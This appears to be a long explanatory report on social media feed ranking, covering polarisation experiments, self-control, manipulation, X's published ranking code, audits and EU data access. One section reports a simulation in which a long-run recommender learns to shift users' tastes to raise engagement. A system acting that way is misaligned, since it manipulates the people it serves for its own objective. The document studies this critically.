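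Participants' trust in others rose slightly, but the researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with opponents, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Add News was designed to improve that knowledge but didn't. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations on a separate index), mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", even if it reduces hostility. A company that ranked by its users' satisfaction might therefore drop a design that made them less hostile.

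Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. The researchers don't know why. They conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without losing engagement. The figures support this for X but not for Facebook or Reddit, and the reports described earlier suggest that Facebook has abandoned changes because of small losses in engagement. Diverse Approval reduced time on X and did not significantly change it on the other two platforms.

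The polarisation result calls for some caution. It passed the usual 5% threshold, but the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one passing by luck. Three passed, and two of those, time on X and people's experiences, met the stricter 1% threshold, so luck is unlikely to explain everything. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that the treatments affected who dropped out. Jigsaw helped pay for the two rankers that used its software, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

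### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and dates | People and duration | What changed | Effect on attitudes | Company's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | About 44,000, three months | Time order replaced ranking | None detected | Meta's researchers took part |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 4,965, seven weeks | Ranking on or off | On: 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: none detected | None |
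| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 1,256, ten days | Hostile posts moved down or added | 2 to 2.5 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party | None |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386, six months | Five new rankers | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower | None from the three platforms; Google's Jigsaw paid part of the cost |

The researchers changed different things on Facebook and X, so the table doesn't show that ranking has no effect on one platform and a large effect on the other. Time order on Facebook brought in more political posts and more untrustworthy ones while removing uncivil ones, and these changes may have cancelled each other out. On X, Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to cause hostility.

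X is also more political than Facebook. Nearly half the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook, although the two teams classified posts differently. The same change in ranking can therefore affect more political posts on X.

The studies didn't all find the same kind of effect. On X in 2023, people's opinions changed but their feelings about the parties didn't, while in 2024 their feelings about the other party changed. Someone can become more worried about immigration without disliking Democrats any more than before, so whether the algorithm polarises people may depend on whether a study measures opinions or feelings about the parties.

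Working with the company gave Guess and colleagues a much larger sample and reliable records of what people saw. The independent teams had to rely on browser extensions, which don't reach phone apps, or on participants' reports that they had used the right feed. Unannounced changes to a platform's ranking can affect independent studies too. Gauthier and colleagues say X could have altered its system during their study without their knowing. Bagchi and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed while the study runs.

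### From individuals to whole societies

All four experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. If a ranking changes what people post, both groups see the result, so comparing the groups misses the effect of those posts, as it does in companies' A/B tests. Participants with a time-ordered Facebook feed, for example, still saw posts from friends who had the ranked one. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues offered this as one explanation for their result.

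This blind spot could be large for politics. Suppose researchers had randomly given a few thousand Poles Facebook's old weights after 2018. The Polish party that blamed the new weights for its negative posts would still have been writing for everyone else, who had the new weights. The experiment might therefore have found almost no difference, even if the new weights had changed the tone of politics across the country. Milli and colleagues call these "general equilibrium" effects and note that the actual Facebook experiment wasn't designed to capture them.

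Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone. The rankers would then also run on phones, people who had become less hostile would share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but people who write posts also adapt in less helpful ways. Nobody who wrote the posts in the experiment knew about the bridging scores. Once writers knew, some would learn to word their posts so that the software rated them as compassionate, much as people on X learned to write posts that attract replies.

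The length of these experiments is another limit. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough, because users generally adjust to a new ranking within about three months. This is more convincing for habits of use than for political attitudes, which people may form over many years. None of the experiments lasted long enough to tell whether a small effect would build up over a decade of daily use or stop growing after a month.

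A company could get closer to an answer by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions and comparing them with the rest. Most people would then be in the same group as their friends and local politicians. National politicians would still write for both groups, and an effect as small as the ones above would be hard to detect with only a few dozen regions to compare. Outside researchers would also need the company's consent, because they can't run such a test with a browser extension.

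## When does a personalised feed weaken a person's autonomy?

Autonomy is the capacity to run your life by wishes and reasons that you accept as your own. A personalised feed could weaken it by exploiting lapses of self-control, by influencing people in ways they can't see, or by changing what they want. These are separate complaints, because someone might overuse an app whose workings they understand, or acquire a new taste from a feed they look at for ten minutes a day. A feed can also change someone's opinions without weakening their autonomy, as a friend with a good argument can.

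Philosophers often describe self-control using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wishing not to want the video. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they learn from behaviour, which doesn't reveal such desires. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how often people watch things they wish they didn't want to watch.

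### Lapses of self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure addiction, which they define as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes you want more of it tomorrow, and self-control problems, where you use more than you would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phone.

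To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Most of them couldn't override a limit on the spot. Participants weren't paid to use the tool, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end of the twelve weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. People who expected to stick to their plans would have no reason to pay for a tool that only restricts their options.

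The best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. It comes from combining these measurements with an economic model in which extra use today strengthens the habit and so increases use tomorrow. This raises the effect from 22 minutes to 48 in the long run, so more than half of the estimate depends on how the model treats habit. However, the researchers cautiously assumed that the limits had removed people's self-control problems entirely, and most of the alternatives they tried gave a higher figure.

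Participants also varied widely around the average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms, and that the surveys guided people through setting their limits.

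The experiment's main limitation for studying ranking is that it measured time in whole apps, including private messages and web searches as well as the feed. Nobody compared the same app under two rankings, so the 31% does not measure the share of use that ranking causes. To find that share, researchers would have to separate addictive features from those that are merely engaging. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would choose in advance to have the feature. Most people would presumably choose a funnier feed, even if they then used it for longer.

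### Users who wish an app didn't exist

People with good self-control can also feel stuck with an app. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The students knew that the researchers might later offer them a random amount, but only if it was at least what they had asked for, so they had a reason to answer honestly. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram.

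The researchers then asked about turning the app off for all participating students at the university, including the person answering. Now TikTok users were willing to pay $24 on average to make it happen, and Instagram users $6. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, the two averages fit on one scale:

| Situation | Value to the average TikTok user over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
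| Other students use it, and so does this one | −$24 |
| Other students use it, but this one doesn't | −$79 |

A student acting alone can choose only between the last two rows, and −$24 is better than −$79. Using TikTok is therefore sensible even for someone who would rather it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an earlier working paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), points out that this can happen to fully rational people with no self-control problem. Time limits and feed settings can't solve it, because they change only one person's use. Students would have to leave together, or someone would have to change the app for all of them.

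By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the app on campus. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. TikTok does worse by the first method and Instagram by the second, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the general finding. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, which suggests that respondents weren't just expressing a dislike of technology.

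Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. That fear depends on what other students are doing, and would exist to some extent however the app ranked posts. A ranking could still make it worse, for instance by favouring pictures of parties the user didn't attend. Bursztyn and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on features of that kind. They also note that college students don't represent all users.

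### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. Persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion takes away their other options, but in both cases they usually know what is happening. People who have been manipulated find out later, if at all, and then feel "played".

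Some everyday nudges are manipulative under this definition. A nudge is a change to the setting in which people choose, made to influence their choice. A nutrition label is a nudge that works openly and helps people think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works best on people who don't notice it. Susser and colleagues add that the placement may still be justified if the benefit is large enough.

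In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to each person, using data about them. A cafeteria arranges its shelves the same way for everybody, but a feed can record when each user hesitates and rearrange itself in response. Susser and colleagues, who cite Yeung on this point, think this continual adjustment makes digital platforms especially well suited to manipulation.

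An ordinary feed fits some parts of the definition better than others. Most users know that an app selects posts for them, but they can't easily find out why a particular post appeared, so the influence is at least partly hidden. The feed can also exploit a weakness, as the illness videos did during two weeks of worry. Intention is harder to establish, because a model had learned that such videos hold the attention of people who behave this way, and nobody at the company decided to use this person's fear. The case for intention is stronger once staff know what their formula does and leave it in place. X's head of product has said that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more ragebait.

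Advertising offers a clearer example. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents describing how the company could work out when young people felt "anxious", "useless" or like a "failure". An advertiser who timed a diet advertisement to those moments would meet every part of the definition. Facebook said it had never used the information to target teenagers, but according to Susser and colleagues it didn't deny that it could.

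One could also loosen the definition of manipulation to cover a company that doesn't want to exploit anyone but also doesn't care whether its feed gives people good reasons for what they do. Many more feeds would then count as manipulative, as would much ordinary advertising, and calling something manipulative would be a somewhat weaker criticism.

### Changing what people want

Anything people watch may change their tastes, and usually nobody minds. Personalised feeds raise a concern because the system might benefit from changing them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues explain how this could happen without anybody planning it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Some tastes are easier to serve, because more content suits them or because people who have them respond more strongly or more predictably. A system optimised for engagement over months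 can therefore increase it by moving people towards those tastes.

In the simulation, the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to exp(β × value), where β describes how consistently the user follows their taste. A user choosing between a video worth 1 to them and a video worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 4. The simulated users follow one taste inconsistently (β = 1) and another consistently (β = 4).

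Suppose moving someone from the first taste to the second takes three rounds, each bringing 0.5 units of engagement (an invented figure). Over ten rounds, leaving the user alone brings 10 × 0.73 = 7.3 units. Moving them brings 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.98, or about 8.4. A system that maximises engagement only in the next round would never start moving them, because 0.5 is less than 0.73. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole sequence of choices, could learn to move them because doing so brings more engagement in total.

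Carroll and colleagues trained both kinds of system on simulated users. They also trained a long-run system with a modified goal, which gave it credit for choices that would have suited the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged in three ways:

| Judged by | One step ahead | Long run | Long run, modified goal |
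|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run system got the most engagement, but it led people to choose items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The modified goal prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30% of what the ordinary long-run system achieved, which a company would be unlikely to consider slight.

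The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, as it was designed to. The researchers chose a setting in which changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender, and their simulated users readily adapt to whatever they are shown. They say that real settings may differ, and that the extent of such influence "has yet to be measured". Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations. A company that keeps whichever formula brings the most people back after six months also selects for long-run engagement, though much more crudely.

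Evidence from live platforms is still limited. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes experiments with conflicting results on whether recommendations widen or narrow what people consume. What people want is harder to observe than what they consume. In the experiment on X, people kept following accounts they had found through the ranking, which shows a lasting effect on users but doesn't show that the system benefited from it.

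An experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform shows how hard it is to tell whether a feed has changed users' tastes or helped them discover tastes they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users until each had received one. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week. Eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher, although the boost had ended.

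According to the researchers, many of these people already liked celebrity videos, which the system had rarely shown them. Their response to the reminder gave the system new evidence, and it changed their feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations that were videos about games was about 4% larger than in the control group, and the share that were about books was 2.4% smaller. If the researchers are right, the system learned more about its users, whose tastes stayed the same. But users also watched a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category. Better matching would explain that, but so might a change in the users, and usage logs alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

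### The case for personalised feeds

Some selection is unavoidable. A time-ordered feed gives the most influence to whoever posts most often, and a random feed would bury nearly everything the user cares about. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, argue that anyone who designs a setting for other people's choices will influence those choices. A feed's influence on people is therefore not in itself an objection to it, but this is no reason to prefer one ranking goal over another.

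Personalisation also saves a lot of work. A typical user of the Chinese platform receives about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. Nobody could pick those by hand from the billions available. Brown compares a feed's suggestions to those of friends, which are often a relief, and argues that they can even help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify began recommending more and more series and music with lesbian or bisexual themes.

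This kind of self-discovery can go wrong when people don't know the reason for a recommendation. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts to see less of her relatives. But the system had chosen the posts mainly based on the neighbourhood she lives in.

Many people like or skip posts on purpose to teach a feed what they want. This gives them some influence, but they have to guess how the system will react, and Brown cites research showing that their theories are often inaccurate. Trying to teach the feed can also make them slightly less free, as when someone avoids an interesting video for fear of getting many more like it.

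The paternalism objection applies to the self-control account, which, like the two-selves model, gives a person's advance plan priority over their choice in the moment. But plans aren't always wiser or more authentic. Someone may resolve to watch fewer comedies out of guilt, or because their friends think comedies are stupid. About 42% of participants in the screen-time experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones. People paid to cut down reported better concentration but no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression, although a few weeks may be too short to tell.

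This is a good argument against a company or government deciding what people's better selves want and imposing it on everyone. It is a weak argument against limits that people set for themselves. It also applies to current feeds, because a system that responds to every pause and click already favours users' impulses, and most users never chose that.

### Friction, disclosure and a different goal

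If the problem is self-control, people need something that slows them down at the moment of temptation but still lets them change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the limit tool. Some could extend a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. A short wait can be enough if temptation fades quickly, because people are then deciding about later use, when they will feel less tempted. The tools built into Apple and Google phones mostly let people override a limit immediately.

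Features that add friction should also stay out of the ranking system. The sleep reminders appeared as videos in the feed, so the system used people's responses to them to choose what to show next. The company could avoid this by using a reminder that covers the screen and keeping people's responses to it out of the training data.

Hidden influence calls for disclosure. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. The explanation has to be specific to be useful. "Based on your activity" would have confirmed Farah's mistake, while "popular in your area" would have corrected it. But disclosure doesn't restore self-control, since people may know exactly why a video appeared and watch it anyway.

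If a system can better meet its goal by changing people, neither remedy removes the incentive, and the company has to alter the goal. One option is the modified goal from the simulation, which gave the three ways of judging an item equal weight. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes capping how far the system can shift a person's preferences, both in total and in a single step, from how they would have developed under some baseline. Both proposals require the company to choose the baseline and estimate tastes that it can't observe. A random feed is an odd model of how tastes develop naturally, and a strict cap might hold back someone who was enjoying learning about opera.

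A company could also reward its system only for a person's next response, so that changing the person's tastes would earn no later reward. In the simulation, though, the system trained this way still changed people's tastes, but by less. A company that stopped using long-run measures altogether would also lose a safeguard, since Facebook needed two years of such measurements to find out that clickbait made people less active.

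## What can users and outsiders see of how a feed is ranked?

On many apps, users can open a menu beside a post and ask why it is in their feed. Facebook has offered this since 2019 under the heading "Why am I seeing this post?", and TikTok added a similar notice in December 2022. The answers come from a short list. On TikTok, the reasons include that the user commented on similar videos, that they follow the account and that the video is popular in their country.

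In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. They ran automated accounts, so they knew everything each account had done. TikTok told some accounts that they were seeing a video because of their comments, although those accounts had never posted one. Many other reasons were general enough to fit almost any video.

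A platform's explanation for why a user saw something can also be true but omit the reason that matters most. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) bought ads on Facebook for *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, so they knew whom they had asked Facebook to reach. When they targeted people by several traits, Facebook listed only one in its explanation to users, usually the most common one. An advertiser looking for people with a rare illness could therefore add "uses a mobile phone" to the criteria, and Facebook would list the phone instead of the illness.

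Even an accurate notice covers only some of the data that went into the prediction model. In the illness example, "you watched similar videos" would be true, but the user still wouldn't know that the model predicted three minutes of viewing, how heavily the formula weights viewing time, or which product metric led the company to keep that formula.

Some companies also show users the interests they have inferred. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 963 American Facebook users to open the page where Facebook listed theirs. 74% hadn't known the list existed, and 27% said it didn't describe them accurately. Facebook used the list for advertising. A ranking model like Phoenix doesn't need named interests. A company can still produce a readable list for such a model, but users can't tell how closely the ranking follows it.

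Companies' general descriptions cover more of the system. Since 2023 Meta has published "system cards" that list signals and predictions behind its feeds. TikTok wrote in 2020 that finishing a long video counts for more than living in the same country as its creator. Readers can learn from these descriptions what the model predicts and sometimes which weights are larger, but not by how much. The descriptions can also omit important practices. Forbes reported in 2023 that TikTok staff could push chosen videos to a set number of views, a practice called "heating" that the company had not disclosed. According to an internal document, heated videos made up around 1 to 2% of daily views.

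A personal data download contains the raw records of a user's activity. TikTok's file lists the videos a person watched and when, along with their likes and searches. The worried user could find the evening when the illness videos began and check what they had watched just before. But the file covers only the inputs and the result, and leaves out the predictions, the weights and the candidates that ranked too low to appear.

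### What X has published

Code comes closer to the goal itself, and X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its releases have covered the three layers unevenly:

| Release | Prediction model | Ranking formula | Product metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Training code, but no trained models or data | Weights, in a separate file | Measures of Elon Musk's own experience |
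| January 2026 | Code for running the model, but no trained model | Predicted actions, but no weights | Nothing |
| May 2026 | A small demonstration model | Still no weights | Nothing |
| August 2026 | Full training code and synthetic data, but not the live model | Weights | Some settings that vary between test groups, but no test results |

On 10 January, Musk said that X would publish all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertising, and repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). But the first release, on 20 January, left out the weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and gave a false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, couldn't reproduce the ranking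 because he had the code but not the model.

The next release came on 15 May, by which time four updates had been due. xAI added a runnable version of the whole process, with new components for ads and for analysing post content. helloai called the accompanying model a "toy" and noted that the release did not include the full one.

The August release was 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It included the weights, the filters, spam-scoring systems and the code that trains Phoenix. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* reported that X held back some rules for detecting abuse and some parts connected with Grok, its language model. The missing parts include some of Grok's prompts and, despite Musk's promise in January, the auction that selects advertisements.

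The largest gap in what outsiders can see is the live model. X supplied synthetic data so outsiders could try the training code, as Antipov describes, but a model trained on that data learns the habits of invented users, not real ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued about the 2023 release that data matter much more than code, because two algorithms trained on the same behaviour will usually make similar recommendations, while one algorithm trained on two different sets of behaviour may not. The Institute also accepted that Twitter couldn't publish its trained models or data without violating users' privacy. That is a good reason not to post the model online, but X could let auditors send test histories to the model and record the scores without giving them a copy.

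Twitter's 2023 code release is still the most revealing about the product metric. The Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) found that Twitter had built a set of measures of Musk's experience and fed them into the system it used for testing changes, so engineers could see whether a change affected the owner's experience before they launched it. The code also labelled authors as Democrats, Republicans or "power users". It doesn't show what engineers did when the figures for Musk fell.

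People have sometimes read too much into these labels. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the German media institute Leibniz-HBI, says in its *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier code directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts. But the measures that CSMaP describes were used in product testing, which is different from adding points to a post's score. Wiedemann's main argument about the January release is stronger. If angry and populist posts attract the most reactions, a model can learn to favour them from the data without anyone writing code to do so. Finding out whether X's model has learned this would take experiments, because the answer isn't in the code.

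### Does X run the code it publishes?

On 15 July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and to let outside auditors check that it matched the code running on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Ten days later, the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted that X had not named any auditors or described a procedure. No auditor appears to have published a result since.

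An auditor could check whether X runs the code it published by building the program from the published files and comparing it with the one on X's servers. They would also need to compare the settings and the trained model, both of which change often. The Knight First Amendment Institute explained that Twitter stored its weights separately from the code in 2023 because they changed often. X changed its "not interested" weight four times between August and December, so a match one week might not hold the next.

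Outsiders without access to X's servers can only check whether the feeds users see contradict the code X has published. For example, the published filters remove posts that contain a user's muted words. If volunteers kept finding such posts in their feeds, the running system would have to differ from the public one. If they found none, that would be weak evidence that the two match, since many different systems would also remove those posts.

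Twitter revised the file of weights soon after releasing its code in 2023, and X published a newer version of the code in 2025, but for most of the time in between, people were reading old code. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) incorrectly states that the company never updated the 2023 code.

### The "Under the Hood" pilot

In August X also began testing a tool for people who suspect it of shadowbanning them, or showing their posts to fewer people without telling them. A page called "Under the Hood" lets them download a file of the labels that X attached to their account or posts over the past month and that might have limited their reach. X first offered the tool to a random group of users whose accounts were at least a year old and who had posted at least ten times in a month. Washenko (2026) reported in *X now tells users when local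 laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that in September X added cases in which it had reduced a post's visibility because of a local law.

The labels can explain why an author still gets likes from regular readers but stops reaching new ones. According to Antipov, X may keep showing a post with certain spam labels to the author's followers while no longer recommending it to strangers. One of these labels is called "Spam High Recall". In machine learning, a detector with high recall catches most of what it is meant to find, usually with more false alarms, so an honest author could easily receive this label. Another label can restrict a post about civic matters to the author's own page.

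Many posts reach few people without any label. If Phoenix predicts that hardly anyone will like or reply to a post, the post will rank low and its author's file may be empty. The file also contains totals, so an author may learn that X labelled some posts as spam but not which ones. According to Social Media Today, Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, suggested that users give a chatbot the published code and their own data and ask what affects their posts. A chatbot could explain what a label does, but it couldn't work out what the live model predicted and might offer a convincing guess instead.

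The tool therefore shows decisions made around the ranking, but none of the three layers of the goal. It is also meant for people who post, so someone who only reads gets no list of what X withheld from them.

### From code to consequences

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England. False claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum-seeker spread on X and other platforms, and racist riots followed in several towns. In *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X's recommender system, Amnesty International used the published code to argue that X's design had "played a central role in the spread of false narratives".

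The code supports the first part of this argument, because the 2023 weights favoured posts that draw replies, including angry ones, but the rest needs other evidence. Twitter published the formula sixteen months before the attack and may have changed it by then. Nobody outside X knows what its model predicted for the false posts, or how many of their views came from the For You feed rather than from followers, searches and links on other sites.

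Ofcom, the British communications regulator, concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the violence. That finding does not separate the effect of the posts from the effect of ranking. Some of the posts would have spread in any feed, because accounts with more than 100,000 followers had made the false claim, and a time-ordered feed would also have shown it to many of those followers. Measuring what the ranking added would require comparing the views these posts received with the views they would have received in time order, which takes X's own records or an experiment.

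Amnesty makes a good case that the design created a foreseeable risk. Its claim about how much the ranking contributed to these riots is much less certain. It also blames X for cutting safety staff and restoring banned accounts, which are decisions separate from the ranking code.

### Testing a feed from outside

Auditors can study a feed without seeing any code by controlling the inputs and recording the outputs, most simply with test accounts. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok that signalled interest only by lingering on certain videos. For one account that lingered on sad videos, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it after 36 minutes and 224 videos were about sadness or depression.

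TikTok fairly objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. The experiment showed how the system can respond to someone who lingers on only one kind of video, but not how often that happens. Test accounts also can't show whether the sad videos multiplied because the model learned quickly or because the formula gave a lot of weight to viewing time, since the feed would look much the same in both cases.

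Chance is another problem, because two accounts that behave identically will still see different videos. Suppose, using invented figures, that two identical accounts have 60 of their first 100 videos in common, while two accounts that differ only in whether they linger on illness videos have 45 in common. An auditor who ignored the identical pair would attribute all 55 differences to lingering, when it probably explains about 15.

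Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made test accounts more realistic in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Each bot first replayed a real person's viewing history. Some bots then kept copying that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, especially when the person they had copied watched a lot of partisan material. Those people's own choices seem to have mattered more than the recommendations.

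Donated data record how real people use a platform, including on their phones. For *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) collected TikTok data from 347 users. They estimated that between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos recommended to a user resembled ones that person had already responded to. The rest were closer to exploration. People who donate their data may not be typical, and nobody can rerun their past use with a different ranking.

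Browser extensions, like those used in the studies of X, can reveal what the whole system favours, but not which layer is responsible. Companies can also try to stop such studies. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, ended a study of Instagram with about 1,500 volunteers after what it described as threats from Facebook. Facebook said the project broke its rules on collecting data.

### Access under Article 40

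The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to request data that no browser extension can collect. Article 40 of the act applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask these platforms directly for data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts. For internal data, they apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, often Ireland.

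The regulator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. It then sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, because it doesn't have the data or because releasing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

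Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Under the rules they may request, for example, data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. Those results could show outsiders which changes a company tried, how each one affected the product metric and which ones it kept. The other sources reveal this only through leaks and occasional traces in published code.

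By December 2026 the procedure was a little over a year old. Regulators have up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so one sent on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision. Researchers then have to obtain the data, analyse them and publish, which left little time to finish studies.

Researchers' access to public data has a longer history, with more problems. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting this data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

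Article 40 also limits who can apply and what they can study, and a better procedure wouldn't change that. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, so a study of the British riots might not qualify. A user who wants to know why their own feed is full of illness videos can't apply.

### Does disclosure help people game the system?

Companies often say that if they published more, spammers would use it. Some people do try to use what is already public. *x-algo*, a project built on X's May code, includes a "growth toolkit" that scores draft posts and suggests improvements. Partial disclosure can also lead to confident advice with little basis. After the January release, one post of advice for creators got more than 350,000 views on X, though Thickstun said that nobody could have drawn such conclusions from the code.

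Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either. The Polish party that made its posts more negative after Facebook's 2018 change had never seen the weights. Large publishers and marketing firms can afford to experiment until they find what works, so secrecy leaves ordinary users knowing less than the professionals. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, but adds that this is harder for a company that has dismissed many of its engineers.

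The risk that disclosure helps people game a feed depends on what the company discloses. A spammer who knows the exact threshold of a spam detector can stay just below it, so X has a good reason to withhold some abuse-detection rules. Knowing a ranking weight, such as the one for replies, is less useful for gaming the feed, because an author still has to get real people to respond. If authors provoke quarrels because the reply weight is published, the formula was already rewarding quarrels, and publishing it makes that fault easier to see. X withheld its weights for security reasons in January and released them seven months later.

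Spammers would gain very little from knowing the product metric. If a company announced that it keeps a change only if daily visits rise, nobody could use this to push a post up the feed.

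## What do the controls inside the apps change, and do they work?

People can sometimes change a feed even though they can't see how the app ranks it. In *Updated Controls for News Feed*, Frantz (2015) explained why Facebook was adding settings: "you're the only one who truly knows what is most meaningful to you". Companies have added many more since. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, identified nine common types of control on the five platforms most popular with teenagers, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026). The table sorts the main types by what they change.

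| Control | Examples | What it changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | "Not interested" on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube | The record of what the user likes, and some scores | Input |
| Keyword filter | TikTok's filters, X's muted words | Which items the app may show | Input |
| Topic setting | TikTok's Manage Topics, Instagram's Your Algorithm | The list of interests the app works from | Input |
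| Reset | Instagram's recommendations reset | The record the app has built up | Input |
| Time-ordered tab | X's Following feed | Whether the app uses its ranking formula at all | Neither |
| Typed request | Facebook's Your Algorithm, Dear Algo on Threads | The record of interests, and possibly some scores | Mostly input |

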